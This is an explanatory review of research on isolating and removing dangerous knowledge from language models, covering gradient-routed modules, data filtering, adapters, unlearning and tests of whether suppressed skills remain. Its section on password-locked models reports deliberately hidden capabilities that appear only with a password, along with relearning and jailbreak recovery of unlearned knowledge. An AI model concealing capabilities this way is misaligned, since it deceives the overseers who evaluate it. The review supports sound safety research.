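E₁ is the core, and the other Eᵢ are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if Eᵢ is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, in that order, the setting (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) gives general abilities plus virology.

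A batch of virology text runs through the core and the virology module, and always updates the module. With probability p_as (auxiliary spread), it also updates all the shared parameters, including the core, attention layers and embeddings. Otherwise, the shared parameters stay frozen for that batch.

Every batch of general text runs through the core and updates the shared parameters. With probability p_cr (core robustness), the training program also switches on one randomly chosen module and updates it. This teaches the network to handle general text whether or not a module is on.

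Roland and colleagues measured the effect of both settings on children's stories, using the compute ratio. As p_as rose from 0 to 1, the ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 on retained topics and from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories. It also rose on switched-off topics, from 0.69 to 0.89, or from 0.78 to 0.97 when measured after brief fine-tuning on those topics. Letting specialist text train the shared weights improved every configuration, including those that should lack the subject.

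When p_cr was 0, the network scored 0.98 on general stories with its modules off but 0.87 with one on. When p_cr was 1, the core came to depend on the modules, and its score without them fell to 0.79. Intermediate values gave about 0.93 whether or not a module was on.

Anthropic describes GRAM as freezing the general weights whenever the network learns from specialist text, which corresponds to setting p_as to 0. The main experiment set it to 0.5, so about half of the virology batches also changed the shared weights.

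#### The compute ratio

Raw losses are hard to compare between subjects, because some text is easier to predict and because each further reduction in loss takes more training than the last. The compute ratio converts losses into amounts of training. For each subject, Roland and colleagues recorded how an ordinary model's loss fell while it trained on all the data, and fitted a curve:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

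Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. Inverting the curve gives the number of steps at which the ordinary model reached any particular loss:

s(L) = (A/L)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio of another model is s(its loss) / s(the ordinary model's final loss).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that s₀ is 0, α is 0.1 and the ordinary model finishes with a loss of 2.00. A second model with a loss of 2.14 has a compute ratio of (2.14/2.00)^(−10), or about 0.51, so a 7% higher loss corresponds to 49% less compute. The ratio is good for ranking methods, but it does not give the fraction of questions a model could answer or tasks it could complete.

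### How GRAM compares with filtering, adapters and unlearning

The experiment on children's stories compared the most methods. Four of the 48 topics had modules, and the table gives average compute ratios. A method should score high on retained topics and general stories and low on removed topics.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
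| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM is within 0.02 of filtering in every column. The adapters seem to remove topics better than filtering does, but their general score is also much lower, so part of the difference probably comes from the model being weaker overall. DEMix has the lowest scores on removed topics only because it learned little about any topic.

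The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. Their general data consisted of 13.4 billion tokens of educational web text, 2.4 billion of code and 160 million of scientific papers. The specialist data consisted of about 40 million tokens each of virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics documents and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The scientific papers in the general data served as a control, because without them a network could have seemed to know virology when it had only learned how papers are laid out.

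Each module was a tenth as wide as the core, with 49 million parameters. The LoRA adapters were the same size, but the training order differed. Roland and colleagues first trained a model only on general data and froze it, then trained one adapter per subject on a mixture of specialist and general text. If the labels are complete, no text on those subjects is used to train the shared weights.

GRAM and the adapters came close to data filtering on general, retained and removed subjects. Unlike MaxEnt, both also resisted fine-tuning about as well as data filtering did. With the virology module on, GRAM's compute ratio for virology was about 0.98, compared with about 0.95 for the adapter.

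The developer can also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As this number increased, performance on the module's subject improved smoothly from its switched-off level to about that of an ordinary model, while general performance barely changed. A company could in principle offer partial access to a subject, although a smooth change in average loss does not show which virology tasks become possible at each setting.

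The design of the modules seems to matter less than the training method. In models of 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues trained LoRA adapters with GRAM's update rules and trained small MLP modules with the fine-tuning procedure. The two designs gave nearly the same results when trained with the same method.

### When half the labels are missing

Labelling every document in a training set of billions is unrealistic, so Roland and colleagues also tried GRAM and LoRA in their test with half the labels removed, using models of 400 million parameters. LoRA, like filtering, treated all unlabelled text as general. In GRAM, unlabelled text ran through and updated the core and all four modules.

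With every module off, GRAM's compute ratio on the four specialist subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, it was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the other two. The specialist result is the strongest in GRAM's favour, because filtering is the benchmark for other removal methods and did much worse here.

The experiment has two important limits. First, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module to 1.25% of an ordinary MLP's width to get good results, and they scored only the configuration with every module off, so it is unclear how well such small modules would serve a trusted user. Second, the missing labels were unrelated to the content of the documents. A real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous method described in everyday language, and the labelled examples might not prepare a module for these. Roland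 and colleagues list such errors among their open questions.

#### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation called absorption. Labelled examples first create useful features in a module. When the network later trains on unlabelled text about the same subject, those features are active and already help to predict it. This leaves a smaller error, so training does less to teach the subject to the rest of the network.

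Tan and colleagues explained inoculation prompting in much the same way, except that a prompt accounts for the trait instead of a module. Absorption may also explain why GRAM works with p_as at 0.5. Half of the labelled virology batches updated the shared weights, but the virology module was on at the time and probably supplied much of the prediction.

Several results support this explanation. Cloud and colleagues directed learning about the token "California" into a single entry of a model's activations. Afterwards, the tokens most aligned with that entry included "Oregon" and "Sacramento", even though the researchers had never directed learning about those tokens there. They also trained a small agent to reach two kinds of square in a grid game, with one module for each kind. The modules separated the two behaviours even when the researchers could identify only a few of the squares the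 agent reached. DEMix showed no absorption, as the explanation predicts, because its specialist experts were off whenever the general expert was learning.

A more direct test of SGTM used the gradients of a model trained with complete labels to measure how strongly each kind of text would update each set of parameters if nothing were masked. Spanish stories produced much larger relative updates in the reserved parameters than English stories did. In the general parameters, English stories produced only slightly stronger updates than Spanish stories.

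This shows that the reserved parameters had specialised, but it is only partial evidence for absorption. Spanish text still produced sizeable gradients in the general parameters, and the size of a gradient does not show what the model learns from it. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether absorption occurs in GRAM. They could test this by repeating the half-labelled experiment with the modules turned off for all unlabelled text. If absorption explains GRAM's score of 0.60, the score should rise towards filtering's 0.85.

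*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (Nardo, 2025) describes the module as a "path of least resistance" for dangerous facts in mislabelled text, if it is large enough to hold them. A commenter on the post disagreed and argued that gradients passing back through a module could teach the same facts to earlier layers. The commenter estimated about a 63% chance that the rest of the network would learn significantly more than under filtering, and suggested blocking the gradient behind the module.

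The half-labelled experiment, published ten months later, had the opposite result without any such block. This does not rule out the mechanism, because earlier layers could have learned something, but less than filtering let through.

### Many modules, and several at once

GRAM's four modules provide 16 configurations only if the modules work when combined. Roland and colleagues compared a network with only its virology module on to the same network with all four on. Virology performance was the same, even though training had never used more than one module at a time. When they instead added all four LoRA adapters together, performance fell in every category.

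The researchers do not have a clear explanation for the difference. The reported tests cover six of the 16 configurations: general abilities alone, each of the four subjects by itself, and all four subjects together. The other ten, with two or three subjects each, probably work if the configuration with all four does.

More modules made the separation somewhat weaker. Roland and colleagues increased the number of story topics with modules from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of specialist data fixed, so each module had less to learn from. General performance stayed at about 0.88 and performance on retained topics at about 0.9. Scores on removed topics rose modestly with the number of modules, ranging from 0.65 to 0.74 before fine-tuning and from 0.71 to 0.84 after it.

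A separate module for every source would be impractical with thousands of sources. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes a method that gives each source, such as one encyclopedia article, its own pseudo-random selection of neurons from a shared pool. The source's name alone determines the selection. Switching off an article's neurons largely removed facts that appeared only in that article.

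The random selection stops related articles from systematically sharing neurons. But Roland and colleagues point out that the method does not restrict what the removable text teaches the shared parameters, so it may isolate a broad subject less well than a single fact. A fact about virology that appears in a thousand articles is also much harder to confine than one that appears once.

### Scaling to 5 billion parameters

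Roland and colleagues trained GRAM, LoRA and filtered models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the amount of data with model size. They kept specialist text at 1% of the general data and compared the methods using the configuration that retained only virology. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size, and the gap on removed subjects widened with size for all three methods. Larger models also regained less from fine-tuning.

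They suspect that small models improve on a specialist subject mostly by learning general features of language, which the core also learns. In larger models, more of the improvement comes from knowledge of the subject itself, so removing that knowledge leaves a bigger gap.

Part of the apparent resistance to fine-tuning comes from how it was tested. The attacker had half a million tokens per subject at every model size, which is a shrinking fraction of the training data as models grow. The compute ratio also compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, so a very large model with its virology module off could still be better at virology than a small one trained on everything.

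GRAM's score for retained virology was unexpectedly high at 5 billion parameters, probably because the training program combined batches differently at that size. Large models are trained by splitting each batch into pieces and adding up the gradients. Below 5 billion parameters, all the pieces in a GRAM batch followed the same update rule. At 5 billion, Roland and colleagues mixed general and specialist pieces and froze the relevant parameters separately for each piece.

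In a single test at 200 million parameters, this change raised GRAM's score on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left its score on removed subjects at about 0.7. The jump at 5 billion is therefore not evidence that GRAM retains subjects better at scale. Each method was also trained only once at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, so the chance variation at those sizes is unknown.

### Objections

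#### Some capabilities may be inseparable

A student cannot learn to make vaccines without learning a lot about viruses, and the same is presumably true of a network. Anthropic calls this the deeper open problem and thinks some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it, but argue that routing could reduce the harm. A filter discards a whole document or passage, including anything useful in it. With routing, the network can still learn from the document, and the developer removes only what the module has stored. The Wikipedia experiment partly supports this. SGTM removed at least as much biology as the strict filter and kept more medicine and chemistry, but it still lost much more of both than the weak filter did.

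#### A capable model might work out what is missing

When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted their results on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still help once models could keep learning after deployment or work out the missing knowledge again. A user might also supply that knowledge by pasting a virology textbook into the prompt.

A reply on the forum argued that the obstacle would still be worthwhile, because the attacker would have to supply a large amount of text, which takes computing time, and a company that runs its own model could watch for such text. This defence is reasonable for models that a company hosts but much weaker for models whose weights are public, because nobody monitors what their users type. It also does not address re-derivation, since a model that could reconstruct virology from general biology would need no suspicious prompt.

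#### Prediction loss may not reflect dangerous skills

All of these experiments measured how well a model predicted text rather than whether it could carry out a dangerous task, because models this small would do too badly on practical tests for the results to mean much. Prediction loss usually tracks ability on real tasks, but it averages over many words, most of which have nothing to do with danger. A model might predict virology text much worse on average and still keep the few facts that matter most to an attacker.

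The largest GRAM model is also far smaller than the systems whose misuse most worries developers. GRAM's trend with size is encouraging, but a smooth loss curve would not reveal a threshold above which a model knows enough to be useful to an attacker.

#### Later training could undo the separation

All the GRAM results come from pretraining. Commercial models go through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether these stages would strengthen or erode the separation.

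If a developer instruction-tunes the model with every module on and updates all the weights, virology questions in the tuning data could add virology knowledge to the core. Absorption might limit this, since the virology module would already supply most of the answers. Tuning with every module off would protect the core, but the modules might then fit badly with a core that had changed without them. Researchers could compare these options by instruction-tuning copies of one GRAM model in each way, then fine-tuning the switched-off configurations on virology to see how quickly they improve.

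#### Adapters may be enough

With complete labels, LoRA did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment, and developers already know how to train and serve adapters. GRAM has to be part of pretraining from the first step, and Roland and colleagues expect that adding it to a production system would take significant effort.

They also note that their setup favoured adapters, because each subject had little data and the models were trained on it only briefly. A low-rank adapter might be too small to hold what a model learns from billions of tokens on a subject. Until someone tests that, the reasons to choose GRAM over adapters are that it handles incomplete labels and combinations of subjects better. A developer with a small, well-labelled collection of virology papers and one group of trusted customers has little reason to choose GRAM. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and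 is not sure it ever will.

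## Is a suppressed skill still there?

Suppose a developer trains a model to stop answering virology questions, and fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of virology text brings the answers back. This fast recovery could mean that the network had stored the virology all along. It could also mean that the network lost the virology and relearned it quickly, because it still had general biology knowledge and skill at multiple-choice tests.

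A suppressed model may recover a skill quickly because it still stores the skill, or because its knowledge of general biology and test technique helps it relearn. Giving the same fine-tuning data and computation to a baseline model that was never trained on the skill can separate these explanations, because the baseline also has this knowledge. If the baseline needs about as many examples as the suppressed model, the fast recovery is no evidence that the skill was still stored. If it needs a hundred times as many, the suppressed model must have kept something that the baseline never had.

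In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a suppressed skill is still there, using models with 100 million parameters. They trained one model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a baseline on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the baseline's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They trained a third model, which started from random weights, to imitate the baseline in the same way. When they fine-tuned all three on Korean, the third model learned it about as slowly as the baseline, but the formerly bilingual model recovered it much faster. The same thing happened when the skill was multiplication and division.

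All three networks behaved alike before the fine-tuning, so related knowledge probably does not explain the difference. Something about Korean remained in the formerly bilingual model's weights without showing in its outputs. A developer therefore cannot confirm that a skill has been removed by testing outputs alone, even if they closely match those of a model that never had the skill.

### Password-locked models

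A slow recovery is harder to interpret than a fast one, because the skill may be gone or the fine-tuning may be a poor way of bringing it out. To find out how well fine-tuning works, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that certainly had hidden skills. They trained each one on two kinds of example, which amounts to minimising

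L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(y_weak | x)] − E[log p_θ(y_strong | password, x)]

Here x is a task prompt, y_weak is an answer from a much weaker model, and y_strong is a good answer. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to write code like a 1-billion-parameter model unless it was given the password.

The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as coding and maths, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer carries little information. On a fourth task, explaining faults in code, training on the reference answers never restored the models' full performance, probably because the models could not imitate those answers well.

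Fine-tuning on one skill also unlocked others, including skills locked with different passwords. This suggests that the models had learned a general tendency to answer badly, which training on a few good answers was enough to remove. When only poorer demonstrations were available, reinforcement learning that started from them often recovered most of the performance, as long as they were not too poor.

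These experiments show that fine-tuning can recover a skill that is still present, but not that every skill that returns quickly was present. Nobody had tried to make the locks resistant to fine-tuning. Later researchers did, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews their work. It concludes that even the best methods applied after pretraining withstood only dozens or hundreds of fine-tuning examples. Much of the research from 2026 examines why these methods fail and where the hidden knowledge remains.

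### Facts that nobody could guess

Developers of large models rarely have a baseline model that was never trained on the skill. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid the need for one in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by testing facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of different historical events.

They defined removal in terms of information. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if

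I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another. In other words, the weights would look no different if the true answer had been 1949.

To test this, Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. The retraining facts contained no information about the test facts, so any improvement had to come from information still in the weights. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, three unlearning methods, and questions on historical dates, general knowledge and hazardous subjects. After retraining, the unlearned models scored at least 88% as high as the original model given the same retraining.

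That percentage is measured from a score of zero rather than from chance, so it slightly overstates the recovery. For example, if the original model scored 70% on a test with four options, the recovery measured from the 25% expected by guessing would be about 81%, which is still most of the knowledge.

The result was different for random birthdays the model had learned through fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, accuracy after retraining stayed below 35%, close to the 31.2% reached after the same retraining by a model that had never been taught the birthdays. A method tested only on recently taught facts may therefore look much better than it would on knowledge from pretraining.

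The test also does not work for a skill like coding, because examples of code teach a model to write other code. It could miss facts that the network hides separately, since retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tested a mild version of this problem by training a model to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

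### Two features on one axis

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, used a network small enough to show exactly how a feature can disappear from the output and remain inside. The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The input has 16 features, most of them absent at any one time, and each feature that is present has a strength between 0.2 and 1. The network must fit them into four hidden numbers:

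h = Ex

x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

The encoder E compresses the input x into h, and the decoder U and biases b turn h into the output x̂. ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

With 16 features and four hidden numbers, some features have to share directions. In the main experiment, features A and B point in opposite directions along one axis, so together they contribute e_B(x_B − x_A) to h, where e_B is B's direction. Deleting that axis to erase B also erases A. More generally, if the cosine between two features' directions is ρ, deleting one direction leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length. This fraction is 1 for perpendicular features, 0.75 when ρ is −0.5, and zero for opposite features. In the trained networks, deleting B's direction raised the average error on A from 0.020 to 0.046.

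Training can silence B without harming A. Samanta and colleagues froze the encoder and penalised the network for reporting B. If B is present alone with strength m, its score before the ReLU is

z_B = q m + b_B

where q is the effect of B on its own score and b_B is the bias. The training could push this score below zero, where ReLU hides it, while q stayed positive.

In an invented example, q is 1 and suppression has lowered the bias to −1.2. An input with B at 0.8 then scores −0.4, and one with A at 0.8 scores −2.0, so the output is zero for both. Raising the bias to −0.1 changes the scores to 0.7 and −0.9, and the output is positive only when B is present. Taking the absolute value of the suppressed scores would also produce an output, but it would be 0.4 for B and 2.0 for A, so the output meant to indicate B would be larger for the input with A. A larger output therefore counts as recovery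 only if it distinguishes inputs with B from inputs without it.

The researchers measured detection as the probability that an input with B gets a higher output than an input without it, where 0.5 is guessing. Across 100 networks, detection was 0.505 after suppression. Restoring only B's bias to its earlier value raised it to 0.815, while taking absolute values gave 0.159. Recovery was incomplete, and with the threshold set for about 1% false alarms, the restored networks detected 35.5% of inputs containing B. This is partly because some inputs with B contribute the same amount to h as inputs without it. For example, A alone at 0.3 contributes the same amount as A at 0.6 together with B at 0.3, so no decoder could tell them apart.

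#### When the encoder can change

Restoring the bias no longer worked when the suppression training also updated the encoder. With the encoder and decoder learning at the same rate, the length of B's direction in the encoder fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, which left almost no hidden score for the restored bias to lift above zero. Detection after restoring the bias was 0.501, compared with 0.820 in matching networks whose encoder stayed fixed.

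The main cause was not the penalty on B. Samanta and colleagues took suppressed networks and trained only the other 15 outputs, which shrank B's direction to 0.0025. When they did the same with B absent from every input, its length stayed at 0.2, and training only B's output reduced it just to 0.1756. Because B is independent of the other features, its contribution acts as noise in their outputs. If the rest of the network stays fixed, this noise adds

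(σ_B² / n) vᵀHv

to the loss, where σ_B² is the variance of B, n is the number of features, v is B's direction in h, and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Gradient descent lowers this cost by shrinking v. This is a case of interference.

Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way. Unlearning usually changes weights throughout a language model, yet much of the knowledge survives, perhaps because unlearning is short compared with pretraining. The small network still explains how the same repair can succeed in one model and fail in another, depending on which parameters the suppression could change.

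### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

Someone who cannot fine-tune a model might train a probe to detect the missing skill in its activations. In the experiment with the trainable encoder, a linear probe would have wrongly suggested that B was gone, because it scored only 0.511, barely better than guessing. A more flexible probe built from decision trees scored 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little noise to the activations reduced the 0.722 to 0.502, so the remaining trace of B was real but very faint.

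Even a probe of the right kind can give a misleading score. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to tell passages that a model had memorised, such as a standard software licence, from paraphrases that it had not, and tested each one on a passage left out of its training. They then trained the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to make the two kinds of passage look alike along the direction the probe used. A new probe on the last layer scored 0.000. Reversing its answers gives a score of 1.000, so it is as informative as a probe that is always right, though an auditor might take the original score as proof of erasure.

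Rupa and Andy therefore report the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is higher. This corrected score can never fall below 0.5, so it needs its own comparison with chance. Chance scores can be high because there are so few passages and only the best of five layers is counted. With shuffled labels, 95% of trials gave corrected scores of 0.929 or lower.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model can use what the probe finds. When Rupa and Andy deleted the probe's direction at one layer, the probe's advantage over a control fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model could still recite the passages almost as well as before. Even a randomly initialised network gave the probe some advantage (0.188 on average, compared with 0.323 for the pretrained model). Probes can also miss knowledge that the model still has. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models treated with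 RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous subjects, although jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge.

Fine-tuning is a better test of a usable skill than probing, though probes are more useful for comparing models whose outputs already match. In one of Rupa and Andy's experiments, a model that had memorised a set of secrets learned to imitate one that never had. It stopped reciting the secrets, but a probe still scored 0.922 on it, compared with at most 0.661 on the model it imitated. This agrees with what Lee and colleagues found by fine-tuning.

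### Recovery from harmless data

Fine-tuning can bring back forgotten facts even when the training data does not contain them. Researchers call this benign relearning, and many had attributed it to the data sharing a topic with the forgotten facts, as when text about wizards helps a model recall a Harry Potter passage. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that shared sentence form matters more.

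One experiment used a version of Llama 2 that had been trained on questions about 200 fictitious authors and then made to unlearn ten of them. The model was tested on the full names of those ten. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about them, such as where they were born. Another contained questions about full names, but only for authors the model had not been made to unlearn.

To measure how alike two sentences are, Yoon and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

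similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sentence

"Cat" and "cart" differ by one edit, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the questions about other authors' names and 0.23 for the questions about the same authors. The questions about other authors' names restored more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods. In one case they restored names after a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none, even though those questions contained the names.

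Unlearning seems to have mainly suppressed the stock phrase in the answers, "The full name of the author is", rather than the names that followed it. Fine-tuning on the same phrase restored it and, with it, the forgotten names. Which knowledge returned depended on surface resemblance to the training data, much as in conditional misalignment.

These results suggest that the knowledge was still stored rather than relearned, because a model that had never read about a fictitious author could hardly guess the author's full name from questions about other people. However, the model had learned about the authors through fine-tuning, and the questions followed unusually rigid patterns, so sentence form may matter less for knowledge from pretraining. On three other benchmarks, when every dataset got the same number of updates, topic mattered much less than earlier work had reported. On one of them,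 even mock Latin filler text brought back about as much knowledge as text about Harry Potter.

The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to paraphrase the questions before unlearning so that they no longer share a pattern. When Yoon and colleagues did this, the model had to suppress the names themselves. After 50 steps of unlearning, the names no longer returned during fine-tuning. The model also kept more of the knowledge it was meant to retain.

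### Changes that are harder to reverse

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation of why unlearning is easy to reverse. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a model's activations vary most. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor components account for the rest. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed a much smaller share of the changes to minor components.

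They derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that relearning reverses in component k:

recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

Here σ_k² is the variance of the activations along the component, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. If cT is 3, a component with a variance of 1 recovers by 95%, and one with a variance of 0.01 by 3%. Dominant components recover faster because many kinds of examples share them.

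Their method, Minor Component Unlearning, leaves the dominant components out of the unlearning loss, so training has to change the minor ones. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure, which retrains the model on some facts and tests it on others. The table compares a strong existing method with and without Minor Component Unlearning.

| Accuracy (%) | Original model | Existing method, before relearning | Existing method, after | With minor components, before | With minor components, after |
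|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Historical dates | 68.4 | 32.7 | 39.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

General knowledge hardly changed. On cybersecurity, the increase during relearning fell from 17.0 points to 5.7, but about half of that improvement came from a higher score before relearning. The final scores are a fairer comparison, and they fell from 37.2% to 31.6%. Much of the resistance came from a related technique, already part of the existing method, that filters dominant components out of the gradient. Without it, targeting minor components reduced the final cybersecurity score only from 55.8% to 52.0%.

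This test may be poorly suited to showing removal, even when the final score is near 25%. Xiao and colleagues describe minor components as holding information specific to individual examples. If their method hides each fact separately, retraining on some facts might leave the others hidden. Deeb and Roger identified this weakness in their own test. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning on the test facts and seeing whether the model learns them faster than one that was never trained on them.

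### Leaving the skill out, or leaving it behind

Data filtering avoids the problem by keeping the model from learning the skill in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version used a classifier to check those documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation, even when they used the classifier throughout training.

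Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the public test of this knowledge, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. On a harder version, where the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, they scored 36.3% and 24.4%, with 25% expected from guessing. The strict filter lowered the MMLU score from 44.9% to 43.2%, while one of the more selective filters left it almost unchanged at 44.8%.

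The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on harmful subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores.

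A filtered model was never trained on the skill, so it can serve as a baseline. If related knowledge were the main reason for fast recovery, the filtered models should have learned quickly too, but they learned slowly. The comparison is imperfect because a strict blocklist also removes some ordinary biology, which leaves the filtered model with less related knowledge. Still, the gap is large, and the fine-tuning tests of GRAM and Selective Gradient Masking showed a similar contrast between filtering and unlearning in smaller models.

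The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, although collecting suitable data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Filtering out toxic text has not given the same lasting protection against toxic behaviour. They suspect this is because toxicity is a trait, which needs no precise knowledge.

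#### Distillation after unlearning

Filtering also requires a developer to sort the whole training set before training begins. Lee and colleagues' alternative starts from a finished model and needs labels for only about 0.01% of the data. They first make the model unlearn a skill, then train a new network from random weights to imitate the model's outputs. Those outputs no longer show the skill, and the new network does not inherit the weights that store it. In their tests, the new networks relearned the skill much more slowly than the unlearned models they imitated, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

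In Lee and colleagues' tests, little of the hidden skill seems to have reached the copies, unlike the habit of answering in German that one model passed on through lists of numbers in the other experiment. The quality of the unlearning still mattered. In arithmetic, RMU kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and left 6.8% on multiplication and division, while MaxEnt kept 80% and left 1.3%. The copy of the RMU model was also less resistant to relearning.

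Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

Here θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β scales the noise. Setting α to 0 changes nothing, and setting both to 1 makes the network entirely random. The damaged network then learns to imitate the unlearned model until it recovers most of the skills it should keep. More damage made the suppressed skill slower to relearn, but the network took more training to repair. At its strongest, this method resisted relearning as well as filtering did, with 60% to 80% of the computation.

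The results were weaker in a more realistic test. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and questions on hazardous subjects, the method slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge by almost 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

### A test for a particular model

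To find out whether a model still has a suppressed skill, a developer would need to compare it with the same model before suppression and with a baseline model never trained on the skill. All three should get the same fine-tuning on the skill, in amounts ranging from a few examples to enough for the baseline to learn it too. At each amount, the developer should try several training settings and keep each model's best score, because one poor setting could make a stored skill look absent.

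The working measure of leakage then becomes a curve. After n examples, with S for each model's score,

leakage(n) = [S_suppressed(n) − S_never(n)] / [S_original(n) − S_never(n)]

A value near 1 after only a few examples means the suppressed model had kept most of the skill. If the curve stays near zero until the never-trained model catches up with the original, the suppression was equivalent to removing the skill, at least for the kinds of fine-tuning tested.

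Some unlearning methods make a model slower to learn anything, which could be mistaken for removal of the skill. So the developer should also teach all three models an unrelated subject and check that they learn it equally fast.

To test for factual knowledge without training a baseline, a developer could plant invented facts in the relevant documents before pretraining. A model that never trained on those documents could only guess the facts, so the developer would know its score in advance. This doesn't work for skills, so the developer could instead train smaller models of several sizes with and without the relevant data, suppress the skill in those trained with it, and see whether the gap in relearning speed between the two groups grows or shrinks with size.

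## What happens when separate modules are combined?

Fine-tuning and probing test one configuration at a time, but a developer may want to run several modules together. For example, a hospital that defends its own computer systems could need both the virology and cybersecurity modules, and testing each alone does not show how they will work together. In Roland and colleagues' tests, GRAM's modules kept working when combined, while LoRA adapters did worse.

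Modules with separate parameters still receive the same inputs and feed the same later layers, so their effects can mix.

### Crosstalk between two adapters

With two adapters on, a weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

For an input x₁ from the first adapter's task, the layer's output is

W′x₁ = (W + B₁A₁)x₁ + B₂A₂x₁

The first part is the output with only the first adapter on. The second part, B₂A₂x₁, is the crosstalk that the second adapter adds to the output on the first adapter's inputs. A₂ determines which input directions the second adapter responds to, and B₂ determines which output directions it changes. If A₂x₁ is zero, there is no crosstalk in this layer.

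*SeqLoRA* (Parsa, Simsar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a task's inputs usually vary in too many directions for the crosstalk to be exactly zero. As an approximation, it requires A₁A₂ᵀ = 0, which makes the two adapters respond to perpendicular input directions. If A₁ is (1, 0) and A₂ is (0, 1), an input of (1, 0) produces no crosstalk, but an input of (1, 0.5) gives the second adapter a signal of 0.5.

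Making adapters orthogonal reduces interference only to the extent that each task's inputs lie along its own adapter's directions. In a simplified linear model, Parsa and colleagues show that interference is proportional to the input variation outside those directions. This favours learning the directions from data over fixing them at random, even if both choices are orthogonal. In tests on image generators with up to 101 added concepts, such as particular people and objects, their method had the least leakage between concepts of the methods they compared.

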